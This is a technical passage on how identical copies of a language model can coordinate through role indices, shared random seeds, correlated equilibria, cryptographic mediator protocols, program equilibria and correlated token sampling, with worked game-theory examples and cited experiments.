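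An index alone is enough to give the copies different roles, but a shared random seed can also vary which copy gets which role. With a fixed index, copy 7 always gets the same role, which is a problem if the role is demanding or copy 7 runs on a slow machine. A new seed each round changes the assignment, though a round counter also does this and distributes the roles more evenly. In a single round, a random seed gives every copy the same chance of a good role, which a fixed assignment can't do. It also prevents outsiders from predicting which copy will do what, provided they can't get the seed. If the developer needs none of this, a fixed index is simpler and easier to debug.

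Language models can use an index, but they need a rule that connects it to the work. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of one model had to clear eight targets in ten steps without communicating. In the spreading version of the task, copies that picked the same target in the same step collided and got nothing. The prompt instructed each copy to work out a division of labor from the scene and its own role.

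At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, copies with identical descriptions finished 0.7 percent of the episodes. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7 percent, and calling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100 percent. Keeping the descriptions identical but raising the temperature to 0.7 increased it to only 12.7 percent. If two copies sample independently from the same distribution over eight targets, they pick the same target at least an eighth of the time, whatever the temperature. Without the instruction to divide the work, even "Leader" and "Follower" finished no episodes at temperature 0, because those names don't determine which copy takes which targets.

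Accidental differences in the input can have the same effect as an index. When Yuan and colleagues showed one copy the targets in reverse order, copies with a plainer reasoning prompt improved from 41 to 95 percent in the spreading version but fell from 97 percent to 0 in the matching version, where both had to pick the same target. This happened because each copy tended to start at the top of its own list. The order of the list also matters in the procedure above, which requires a common order for the roles because two copies that shuffle differently ordered lists can end up with the same job.

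### Choosing a rule for all the copies

If two copies have the same seed and the same input, one can't depart from a plan, for example by abandoning the seed, unless the other does too. Decision theorists disagree about how a copy in this position should reason about its choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes, so a copy that follows it treats the other copy's choice as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it indicates, a copy treats its own choice as evidence of the other's.

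In the spreading game without indices, the evidential reasoner expects to lose with either pick. The causal reasoner looks for the side that the other copy is less likely to choose. But as it leans toward tails, it has reason to think the other copy is doing the same, which makes heads look better. Both copies end up settling on the same side, so both lose.

Hofstadter argues that one's own reasoning is a guide to the reasoning of others. He compares this to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13 and get 39, though neither has influenced the other. But when he sent twenty friends a one-round prisoner's dilemma, expecting most to reason their way to cooperation, fourteen defected. Two runs of one model with the same input and the same random draws carry out the same computation, so predicting one from the other doesn't require assuming that both are rational.

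Once the copies have indices, their inputs differ and they can act differently. They still have one rule in common, namely the function from seed and index to action. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out an algorithm, UDT1.1, that makes this function the thing to be chosen. Before looking at its input, the algorithm gives every possible rule f a score:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

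The sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability the algorithm assigns to that history if it follows rule f. The algorithm finds the rule with the highest score, then looks at its input and takes the action the rule gives for that input.

Two copies with indices 1 and 2 that must pick different sides of a coin have four possible rules for turning an index into a side. Two of the rules ignore the index, so both copies pick the same side and lose. The other two always win, but only if both copies use the same one. This is easy for identical copies, because any fixed way of breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, gives both the same answer. By choosing a rule, the copies only have to make the same choice instead of different ones. A copy that considered only its own action could get stuck, because copy 1 can't tell whether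 heads will win without first working out what copy 2 does with its different index.

Adding the seed increases the number of possible rules. In the one-channel game, where exactly one of two copies should transmit, two seed values and two indices allow sixteen rules. Four of these have exactly one copy transmit for each seed value. In two of the four, the same copy transmits under both seeds, while in the other two, which copy transmits depends on the seed.

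A developer who writes the rule into every copy would make the same choice by causal or evidential reasoning, since writing the rule causes what all the copies do. But once a copy has seen its seed and index, following the best rule may no longer be in its own interest. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the best rule is to have a coin flip determine which copy defects while the other cooperates, but the copy assigned to cooperate would then do better by defecting. If it cares only about its own payoff, it would defect at that point whether it reasons causally or evidentially. A copy using UDT1.1 would keep to the rule it chose before the coin landed. Copies that care about their total payoff would also keep to it, since the total is 6 if both follow the rule and 2 if both defect.

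### Learning roles from a meaningless signal

When nobody can assign indices, identical agents can
still work out different roles for themselves. Cigler and Faltings show how they can do this using a common signal unrelated to the task. Their problem has N agents and C channels, with at least as many agents as channels. In each round, all the agents see the same signal, a random integer with K possible values.

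Each agent keeps a table that lists, for every signal value, either a channel to use or an instruction to stay quiet. At the start, it fills the table with channels chosen at random. When a signal value comes up, the agent looks at that line of its table and does one of two things:

- If the line lists a channel, the agent transmits on it. After a success it leaves the line alone. After a collision it changes the line to "quiet" with probability p.
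- If the line says "quiet", the agent listens to a randomly chosen channel. If that channel is free, the agent writes it into the line. Otherwise it leaves the line alone.

With one channel, eight agents and p = 1/2, all eight collide the first time a given signal value comes up. About half of the remaining agents then drop out each time that value comes up. If the last ones all drop out together, no agent transmits and all eight try again. Once one agent transmits alone, it keeps the channel for that signal value, since it has no more collisions and the others never find the channel free.

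Cigler and Faltings prove that the agents reach an assignment with no collisions and no idle channels for every signal value. They also prove that the expected time to do this is polynomial in the number of channels and signal values, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Since the signal determines which assignment the agents use, the result is an efficient correlated equilibrium.

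The agents must share the signal, but each needs its own random draws to fill its table and back off. If one seed produced those draws for every agent, the agents would all choose the same channel, collide, drop out and return at the same time, and repeat this forever.

More signal values make the outcome fairer. With a single value, the agents that win channels keep them permanently. With many values, each agent has a separate chance of C/N to win a channel for each one, and luck evens out. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 if all the agents win equally often and 1/N if one agent wins everything. In their scheme it comes to

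J = CK / (CK + N − C)

For twenty agents and one channel, the fairness index J is 0.05 with one signal value and 0.51 with twenty. Even with twenty values, a given agent has a 36 percent chance of never winning the channel. Raising J to 0.9 takes 171 values. In experiments with 64 agents, learning time grew roughly in proportion to the number of values. Agents that already hold many slots can improve fairness by backing off more readily than the rest.

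In the tests with noise, 32 agents received feedback on whether a transmission had succeeded or a channel was free. The share of successful transmissions dropped sharply once about 1 percent of this feedback was wrong. Misread signals caused a similar drop only when they made up about 10 percent of all signals.

A rough calculation for one channel helps explain the gap. In a settled group, 31 agents are listening, and any agent that wrongly hears silence will take the channel the next time that signal value comes up. With 1 percent errors, at least one of the 31 makes this mistake in about 27 percent of rounds. By contrast, an agent that misreads the signal only looks up the wrong line of its table, where the entry is usually also "quiet". The main danger is that the one agent entitled to transmit misreads the signal and leaves the channel silent.

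Forgetting does even more damage. In the one-channel tests, Cigler and Faltings randomly replaced agents with new ones that had blank memories and tried to transmit on every signal. When each agent's chance of being replaced in any round was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, depending on the number of signal values, the group did no better than agents that transmit at random with probability 1/N, which succeed about 37 percent of the time for the same reason as the thinkers with separate dice. Instances of a language model that start each task without memory would have the same difficulty unless the developer stored their tables.

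Cigler and Faltings report that Wang and colleagues built the method into a wireless network, using the transmitted data packets as the signal, and got two to three times the throughput of a standard random-access protocol.

Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, extend the idea beyond channels. Their signal is a random number between 0 and 1. Each agent divides this range into equal intervals, assigns an action to each, and occasionally tries a different strategy to see whether its own payoff improves. Agents don't need to see one another's actions or payoffs. In one of the paper's example games, the only Nash equilibrium gives each of two players about 1/3, while a correlated equilibrium gives each about 1/2.

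The method makes the agents usually play the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by committing in advance to a fixed action. Borowski and colleagues point out that agents without a common signal can't be sure of reaching this result, because they choose independently in each round.

This general method is slow. The agents test each strategy over a long phase, whose length depends on how small a payoff difference they need to detect. If two agents must detect differences of 0.1 when payoffs range from 0 to 1, the formula gives phases of more than 100,000 rounds. A developer who can assign indices and write the rule can give the agents different roles in the first round.

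## Copies with different interests

Copies of one model often work for different people. For example, two shops might each use a copy to book delivery slots, with each owner writing their own copy's instructions. A high total payoff is then not enough to keep both copies to a plan, because an owner may gain if only their own copy departs from it.

The game of Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, has this problem:

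| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both copies had to follow the same rule, the best rule would be to swerve every time, for 6 points each. But an owner who expects the other copy to swerve can get 7 by instructing their own copy to go straight. Identical weights don't prevent this, because the new instruction changes the copy's input.

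### Four arrangements for Chicken

Neither copy gains by leaving any of these arrangements on its own:

| Arrangement | Both swerve | Only copy 1 goes straight | Only copy 2 goes straight | Crash | Each copy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Public coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Private recommendations, equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5.00 |
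| Private recommendations, best weights | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25 |

The first row is the mixed Nash equilibrium from earlier. Against an opponent that swerves with probability 2/3, swerving earns 6 · 2/3 + 2 · 1/3 = 4.67 on average, and going straight also earns 7 · 2/3 = 4.67.

In the second row, both copies see a coin flip that determines which of them goes straight. The one that goes straight gets 7 and would get 6 by swerving. The one that swerves gets 2 and would get 0 by going straight. Both therefore obey the coin, but they average slightly less than they would with independent draws. With other payoffs, the coin can raise the average. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) uses a version of Chicken in which each player gets 4 if both swerve, and a lone swerver gets 1 while the other gets 5. In that version, players average 3 with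 the coin and 2.5 with independent draws.

The third row is Aumann's device with the letters A, B and C. Copy 1 goes straight on A, copy 2 goes straight on C, and both swerve on B. Since each copy learns only its own recommendation, there are two cases to check:

- A copy that receives "straight" knows that the other received "swerve". Obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6.
- A copy that receives "swerve" thinks it equally likely that the other is swerving or going straight. Obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and disobeying earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

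Different weights can raise the average further. Let x be the probability that both copies receive "swerve" and y the probability of each outcome in which only one does. A copy that receives "swerve" will obey if 6x + 2y is at least 7x, which means that x can be at most 2y. Each copy's average payoff is 6x + 9y, which can be rewritten as

6x + 9y = 0.75 · (x − 2y) + 5.25 · (x + 2y)

The first bracket can't be positive, and the second can't exceed 1 because it is a probability. The average is therefore at most 5.25, and the weights in the last row of the table reach this limit. Garrido-Merchán confirms with a linear program that no correlated equilibrium of this game, symmetric or not, has a total above 10.5. He also shows that correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide in any game with two players and two actions each. So having the owners commit before the draw wouldn't help, as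 long as an owner who declines can still expect the other copy to follow its recommendation.

With the best weights, a copy that receives "swerve" expects the other to swerve with probability 2/3, so it earns 4.67 on average whether it obeys or not. Two copies of the same model may well break this tie in the same way. If both break it by going straight, they crash in every round and get nothing.

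*Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (2026) addresses this kind of fragility with a deviation margin, which is the gain from obeying a recommendation weighted by how often the device gives it. In Chicken, the margin for "swerve" is 2y − x, which is 0 with the best weights and 1/3 with equal weights. Each extra 0.1 of margin lowers a copy's average payoff by 0.075 points. With equal weights, a copy told to swerve should obey even if the other copy swerves on up to a third of its "straight" recommendations. With the best weights, it does better by disobeying if the other copy does this at all.

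### Public seeds and private recommendations

Suppose both copies can read the seed behind the last row, along with the table that maps seed values to actions. For half of the values, the table has both copies swerve. A copy that sees such a value knows the other is about to swerve, so it goes straight to get 7 instead of 6. The other copy can do the same calculation, so neither can rely on the other to follow the table.

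The same reasoning limits every public seed. Once the copies have seen the seed's value, each can compute the other's action, or the other's probabilities if the rule allows private draws. A copy will follow the rule only if its own action is a best response to the other's behavior. The copies' behavior at each value must therefore be a Nash equilibrium, and their behavior over all values is a mixture of Nash equilibria. The three Nash equilibria of Chicken have total payoffs of 9, 9 and 9.33, so no public seed can give both copies more than 4.67.

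Garrido-Merchán describes the mediator in this game as a shared random seed that both policies receive before they act. That description is accurate only if neither policy can use the seed to look up the other's action.

Some games don't need this secrecy. *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) compares Chicken with a Battle of the Sexes game in which the players must choose different actions. They get 6 and 2 if they do so one way, 2 and 6 if they do so the other way, and nothing if they match. Both good outcomes are already Nash equilibria, so choosing between them with a public coin flip gives each player 4 on average, the most that any fair arrangement can give. In Chicken, the total is highest when both copies swerve, but that isn't an equilibrium. A copy will swerve only if it thinks the other might go straight.

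A public message can sometimes replace private ones if its readers interpret it differently. *Coordination through ambiguous language* (Crescenzi, 2022) gives the example of a central banker who promises to hold interest rates if growth is "sustained". Each firm has its own threshold for that word and doesn't know the others', so it is unsure how they interpreted the speech. Ambiguous language is probably a weak tool for copies of one model, which are likely to interpret it the same way unless their owners' instructions lead them to read it differently.

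### Replacing the mediator

The simplest mediator is a server that both owners trust. To get the best weights in Chicken, it picks a random number from 1 to 4. On 1 or 2 it sends "swerve" to both copies. On 3 it sends "straight" to copy 1 and "swerve" to copy 2, and on 4 it does the reverse. The owners must trust the server to draw fairly and to keep each copy's recommendation secret from the other. The company that hosts the model could run the server, unless the company has a stake in the outcome.

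Two copies can't replace the server by talking to each other. However long they exchange messages, each using its own private random numbers, both end up with the full transcript. Given that transcript, one copy's private numbers reveal nothing more about the other's, so the copies act independently from then on. The transcript therefore works like a public seed, and conversation alone gets them only mixtures of Nash equilibria. Dodis and colleagues credit this limit to Imre Bárány.

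Bárány also found a way around this obstacle by adding players. Two people can play the game as if they had a mediator if at least two others join the conversation beforehand and help hide information from each of them. By talking privately with different partners, the two players get related information that appears in no shared transcript. Françoise Forges extended the result to more general classes of games. For copies of a model, the helpers could be further copies, provided that they don't pass on what they learn. The players would then have to trust a group instead of one server.

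Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin kept the mediator but reduced its role. In their protocols, the mediator receives private signals from the players and makes only public announcements, which it computes from those signals without adding randomness.

Dodis and colleagues removed the need for helpers by assuming that the players can't break strong encryption. Their protocol lets two players pick a random pair from a known list so that each learns only its own half. For the best weights in Chicken, the list has four pairs: "swerve, swerve" twice, "straight, swerve" once and "swerve, straight" once. The protocol has four steps:

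1. One copy, the Preparer, shuffles the list, encrypts every entry separately and sends the result to the other copy, the Chooser.
2. The Chooser picks one pair at random without being able to read it. It disguises the Preparer's half, so that the Preparer won't recognize which pair it came from, and adds a secret number to its own half. It then sends both halves back.
3. The Preparer decrypts both. The first half is its own action. The second is the Chooser's action plus the secret number, which means nothing to the Preparer, and it returns this sum to the Chooser.
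4. The Chooser subtracts its secret number and reads its action.

The second step needs a type of encryption that lets someone without the key add a number to an encrypted message. To stop cheating, each player also uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that it followed the steps without revealing its secrets.

The protocol relies on private randomness. If both copies' generators started from the same seed, the Chooser could recompute the Preparer's key and read the whole list.

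Dodis and colleagues prove that, if secure two-party protocols exist, two players who talk before the game can get the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium. Their strategies form a computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player with realistic computing power can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating.

However, encryption can't force a player to finish the protocol. The Preparer learns its action in the third step and could stop there, so the Chooser needs a response that makes stopping worse for the Preparer than finishing. In Chicken, the Chooser can threaten to go straight if the Preparer stops. The Preparer's best reply would then be to swerve for 2 points, whereas it expects 4.67 or 7 points from finishing. The threat is credible because going straight is the Chooser's best reply to a player who swerves.

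In other games, carrying out the threat would hurt the player who made it, so the threat is empty. In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen show that for some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives a variant of the Dodis protocol that avoids them for some correlated equilibria.

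### Who sets the seed

Even when a public seed is good enough, somebody has to choose it. In Chicken with a public coin, the winning copy gets 7 and the losing copy gets 2, so an owner who controls the coin can gain 5 points in every round their copy would otherwise have lost. The owner can draw seeds at random, discard those that favor the other copy, and announce the first one that favors their own, so the number itself need not look suspicious.

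Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, call it crucial that no party controls such a random value and that the parties generate it jointly. One way to do this is for each owner to supply a string of k bits and to use the XOR of all the strings as the seed. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

If at least one owner draws their string uniformly and independently of the rest, the seed is uniform however badly the others behave. To see why, write T for the XOR of everyone else's strings and R for the honest owner's string. The seed equals a given value s exactly when R equals s XOR T. Whatever T is, this picks out one of the 2ᵏ possible values of R, so

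P(seed = s) = Σ P(T = t) · P(R = s XOR t) = Σ P(T = t) · 1/2ᵏ = 1/2ᵏ

where the sums run over all possible values t of T. An owner who draws honestly therefore doesn't have to trust anyone else's draw.

The strings can accidentally fail to be independent. If two owners ask their copies to supply the strings, and both copies use generators with the same seed, the strings will be identical and their XOR will always be all zeros.

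It can also fail on purpose. If the owners announce their strings one after another, the last one can compute the XOR of the others and choose a string that produces any seed they like. The owners therefore need to commit to their strings before anyone reveals one. Dodis and Rabin describe the ideal tool as an envelope that hides a value for a set time and then reveals it unchanged. In software, each owner can publish a cryptographic hash of their string, which is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They reveal the strings only after all the hashes are public, and everyone checks that they match. Two details matter:

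- The hashed text should include extra random characters, because otherwise anyone could find a short string by hashing every possibility.
- It should also include the owner's name. Without it, one owner could copy another's hash, wait for the other to reveal the string and then reveal the same one, which would again make the two strings cancel.

The last owner to reveal still has an advantage, because they can compute the seed before anyone else and refuse to open their envelope if they don't like it. If the group responds by starting over, an owner who refuses once after a bad coin flip wins with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. When there are only two owners, they can agree that whoever refuses must have their copy swerve, so that refusing never helps.

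Larger groups can make refusal harmless. Each owner splits their string into shares and gives one to each member of the group. Any k shares reveal nothing about the string, but k + 1 are enough to rebuild it. If an owner refuses to reveal their string, the others rebuild it. Dodis and Rabin report that, with standard cryptographic assumptions and suitable channels, protocols can guarantee that the honest parties get their result if fewer than half of the parties cheat. Five owners can therefore tolerate two cheaters. With two owners, a single cheater is half the group, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

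A public randomness beacon publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule. It saves the owners from running a protocol to generate them, and anyone can check afterward which number it published. The owners should agree beforehand on which future number they'll use and on the rule that turns it into actions. Otherwise, one of them can pick a number or a rule that suits them. They also have to trust the beacon's operator not to choose the number or learn it early. They can reduce this risk by combining the beacon's number with strings of their own that they commit to before the number appears. A beacon provides only a public signal, so private recommendations still require a mediator or a protocol that gives each party a separate output.

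### Programs that simulate one another

A mediator that acts for the copies can achieve more than one that only makes recommendations. In Chicken, it could promise to swerve for both copies if both owners delegate the choice, and to go straight for the one copy if only one owner delegates. An owner who stays out then gets at most 2, so both can safely delegate and get 6. *CoopEval* (2026) asked language models to design mediators of this kind for four social dilemmas and checked whether it was stable for everyone to delegate.

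Copies that can inspect each other can make similar conditional promises without a mediator. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study games in which each player submits a program that receives the other programs' code and outputs an action. They suggest that the programs could be prompts that people write and language models interpret.

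The simplest such program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is fragile because it defects against any program that implements the same idea in slightly different code. Simulating the other program is more robust, because programs that behave alike get the same treatment. But if each program begins by simulating the other, neither finishes.

Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 for two players. Applied to Chicken, his program swerves with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies whatever the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations sooner or later reaches one that swerves at once, and every program above it then swerves too. Both players get 6. If an opponent goes straight with probability q instead, its average payoff changes by

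q · [1 − (1 − ε)(4 + 3q)]

which is negative for any q above 0 as long as ε is below 3/4. Two copies playing Chicken can thus get more than the best correlated equilibrium offers, and without any shared randomness. They do need access to each other's prompts, which their owners may not want to reveal.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more. Cooper and colleagues show that this process may never end. If ε is 0.1, it halts with probability at most 1/9.

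They fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately, as if it were in the first round of a repeated game. If the count is three, it acts as if it were in the fourth round, and first simulates the previous three. For round one, it runs every program on the sequence with the first three numbers removed, so that they all act immediately. For round two it removes only the first two numbers, and for round three only the first. It then chooses its own action based on this history, for instance by punishing a player who defected.

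Because the programs share a sequence, they always agree on which round they are in, and the simulations always end. A program can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, so it can't cooperate only in simulations. Since many of the simulations are duplicates, storing their results keeps the expected running time finite.

The programs also have private random numbers. If a simulated program reads one, the program simulating it receives a special symbol instead of an action and can treat this as an offense. A language model that samples its answer in the usual way would trigger the symbol, so its owner would have to have it sample using random numbers from the shared sequence.

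Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. In equilibrium, the players can reach any average payoffs that some joint distribution of actions produces, provided that each player gets more than their minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. The minimax payoff in Chicken is 2, so the theorem covers payoffs of 6 each.

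A story about three pirates, numbered 1 to 3, shows what players lose without the shared random sequence. The pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. If any pirate defects and at most one other hires a lawyer, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9. The other pirates can therefore punish pirate 1 for defecting only if they both hire lawyers.

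With a shared sequence, pirates 2 and 3 see the same simulated history and hire lawyers together, so all three pirates cooperate. With separate sequences, pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout one program's simulations but differs between programs. Pirates 2 and 3 each see pirate 1 defect in their own simulations with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does. Both hire lawyers with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Pirate 1 averages 13 in the remaining cases, so it gets 10.75 on average, compared with 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66.

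Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared randomness, no use of simulation can get the pirates to cooperate fully. Roughly, a pirate can defect only when its own chain of simulations is long. Another pirate needs an even longer chain to catch this reliably, which gives that pirate the same opportunity to defect, and the chains can't keep getting longer.

Separate sequences are enough in some games, including those where each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. In one example, a player gains 5 by defecting and loses 3 from each of two punishments. The punishments no longer have to coincide, because each lowers the player's payoff on its own. Defecting then doesn't benefit the player as long as ε is below 1/6.

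### Whether players follow recommendations

*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) tested whether people follow private recommendations. Its 192 participants, most of them undergraduates, played a version of Chicken for money. If both players swerved, each got 7. If only one swerved, that player got 3 and the other got 9. If neither swerved, both got nothing. Each person played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. Participants knew the probabilities behind the recommendations and were told that they didn't have to follow them.

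Different groups received recommendations from four devices. The first implemented a good equilibrium, with the equal weights from Aumann's device. The second flipped a coin between the two pure equilibria. The third implemented a bad equilibrium that included crashes. The fourth did not implement an equilibrium, but its recommendations would have given the highest payoffs if everyone had followed them.

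| Device | Average if all obey | Recommendations followed | Followed by chance | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good equilibrium | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Coin between pure equilibria | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad equilibrium | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Not an equilibrium | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

The fourth column shows how often players' choices would match the recommendations if players ignored the recommendations and played the mixed Nash equilibrium. People clearly responded to the first two devices. They largely ignored the bad equilibrium, although obeying it was in each player's interest if the others did. With the device that wasn't an equilibrium, they followed only 51 percent of recommendations in the last five rounds.

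Even the good device barely raised payoffs above the 5.39 average without recommendations, because both members of a pair obeyed in only 53 percent of rounds. Duffy and Feltovich also describe an earlier experiment by Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma, in which the stakes in Chicken were more lopsided. People followed about 80 percent of recommendations and earned well above the mixed-equilibrium payoff. They usually obeyed more often when their opponent was a program that always obeyed, which suggests that some people disobeyed because they doubted the other player would obey.

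Designing a good device is also hard for people. Anufriev and colleagues had 100 students design devices for simulated players that followed a device only when it was in their interest. Within five attempts, 79 percent of the students found the best fair device for Battle of the Sexes. Only 18 percent did so for one version of Chicken and 30 percent for another, though more than nine in ten found some device that the players would follow. A developer can avoid this difficulty by solving the linear program.

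No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models obey private recommendations from a correlated equilibrium. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) reports the nearest evidence, 201,600 one-shot choices by six deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The models played games from an earlier study of human players and received no recommendations. Neither the people's choices nor the models' satisfied every obedience inequality exactly, so Zhao and colleagues allow each inequality to fail by an amount they estimate from the data. The same method could measure, in units of payoff, how far a model's choices fall short of a mediator's recommended equilibrium.

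A test on language models should include a device like Duffy and Feltovich's fourth. A model trained to follow instructions might follow any recommendation in its prompt, and would then appear to play the equilibrium perfectly on the first two devices. On the fourth, a model that tries to maximize its own owner's payoff and predicts that the other copy will obey should go straight when it receives "swerve". If it swerves, that would show that it was just following instructions, and that a different instruction from its owner might end the coordination.

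## Making one seed produce one choice

The calculations so far assumed that copies with the same seed turn it into the same action. Ordinary code does this easily, but a language model may not, because it writes its answer through a long series of small random choices, and two copies can choose differently at any of them.

### From seed to text

A model that generates text with a seed repeats four steps for every token:

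1. The generator produces the next random number or numbers.
2. The model reads the context, meaning the prompt plus everything written so far, and gives every possible next token a score. The software converts the scores to probabilities.
3. A sampler combines the random numbers with the probabilities and picks a token.
4. The software adds the token to the context and goes back to step 1.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) uses this loop in a proof by induction. If two runs have the same context, the same generator state and exactly the same probabilities, they pick the same token. Their contexts and generator states then still match, so they also pick the same next token, and so on to the end. Once the runs pick different tokens, the argument no longer applies because their contexts differ.

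Two samplers are common. Suppose the next token can be "red" with probability 0.5, "blue" with probability 0.3 or "green" with probability 0.2.

The inverse cumulative distribution sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as the token's probability. Red covers 0 to 0.5, blue covers 0.5 to 0.8, and green covers 0.8 to 1. The generator draws one number u between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token whose stretch contains u. If u is 0.62, the sampler picks blue.

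The Gumbel-max sampler draws a separate number uᵢ for every token i and picks the token with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability. This works like a race in which each token finishes at a random time and likelier tokens tend to be faster. The race is fair in the sense that token i wins with probability exactly pᵢ. If the three numbers are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the finishing times are 1.83 for red, 2.31 for blue and 6.02 for green, so red wins. (Software often computes the same thing by adding −ln(−ln uᵢ) to ln pᵢ and taking the largest result. The added noise has a Gumbel distribution, which explains the name.)

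Both samplers give every token its correct probability, so a user who looks at one run can't tell which sampler produced it. The difference appears when two copies use the same random numbers with slightly different probabilities.

### Slightly different prompts

A role index or a longer log in one copy's prompt shifts that copy's probabilities. For example, the second copy's probabilities might be 0.4 for red, 0.4 for blue and 0.2 for green.

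If the copies draw independently, they pick the same token with probability 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.36. No method can raise this above 0.9. Both copies can pick red at most 40 percent of the time, because the second copy picks red only that often. The limits for blue and green are 30 and 20 percent, so the three limits add up to 0.9.

The gap between 0.9 and 1 is the total variation distance, d, between the two distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which here is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.1. For any two distributions, the highest possible chance of agreement is 1 − d.

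With a shared u, the inverse sampler reaches this maximum in the example. The copies differ only if u falls between 0.4 and 0.5, where the first picks red and the second picks blue. This result is luck, because it depends on the order in which the software lists the tokens. If the order is red, green, blue, the boundaries of green also differ between the copies, and agreement drops to 80 percent.

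Agreement can drop much further. Suppose one copy gives 100 tokens a probability of 0.01 each, and the other moves the first token's 0.01 to the last token. The distributions are only 0.01 apart, but every token from the second onward starts 0.01 earlier on the second copy's line, so the copies agree just 1 percent of the time.

Gumbel-max doesn't depend on the order, because each token keeps its own random number. In the example with 100 tokens it gives 98 percent agreement. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, derive its exact chance of agreement for two distributions p and q:

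P(same token) = Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)

The outer sum runs over the tokens j that both copies can pick, and the inner sum runs over all tokens i. Both copies pick token j when it beats every other token in both copies' races. This is equivalent to j winning a single race in which each rival i runs at the larger of its two relative speeds, pᵢ/pⱼ and qᵢ/qⱼ. Token j's own relative speed is 1, so its chance of winning is 1 divided by the sum of all the speeds.

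For red, the speeds are 1 for red itself, 1 for blue and 0.5 for green, so both copies pick red with probability 1/2.5 = 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.3 for blue and 0.18 for green, so the copies make the same choice with a total probability of about 0.88.

| Method | Chance of the same token |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 36% |
| Shared number, order red, blue, green | 90% |
| Shared number, order red, green, blue | 80% |
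| Shared Gumbel noise | 88% |
| Maximum for any method | 90% |

With only two options, both samplers reach the maximum, though the inverse sampler does so only if the copies list the options in the same order. A developer who can reduce a decision to yes or no therefore loses nothing by using the simpler sampler.

### The limit without messages

If the copies can send messages, they can always reach an agreement rate of 1 − d. The first copy picks a token and sends it to the second, along with the probabilities it picked from. The second keeps that token with probability q/p, or always if q is at least p, and otherwise picks one of the tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the first copy does. In the example, it keeps a red with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches to blue, so the copies agree with probability 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. Daliri and colleagues show that the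 copies can get very close to the maximum with a short message, whose length in bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

This procedure is a coupling in the strict sense, which, as *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, uses both distributions at once. Copies that can't communicate each know only their own. Computer scientists call their problem correlated sampling. Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016), in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, describe a known protocol for it whose chance of disagreement is at most

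2d / (1 + d)

whatever the distributions are and however many tokens there are. For d = 0.1, the copies disagree at most 18 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for copies that can talk. For small d, the cost of silence is at most about a doubling of the disagreement.

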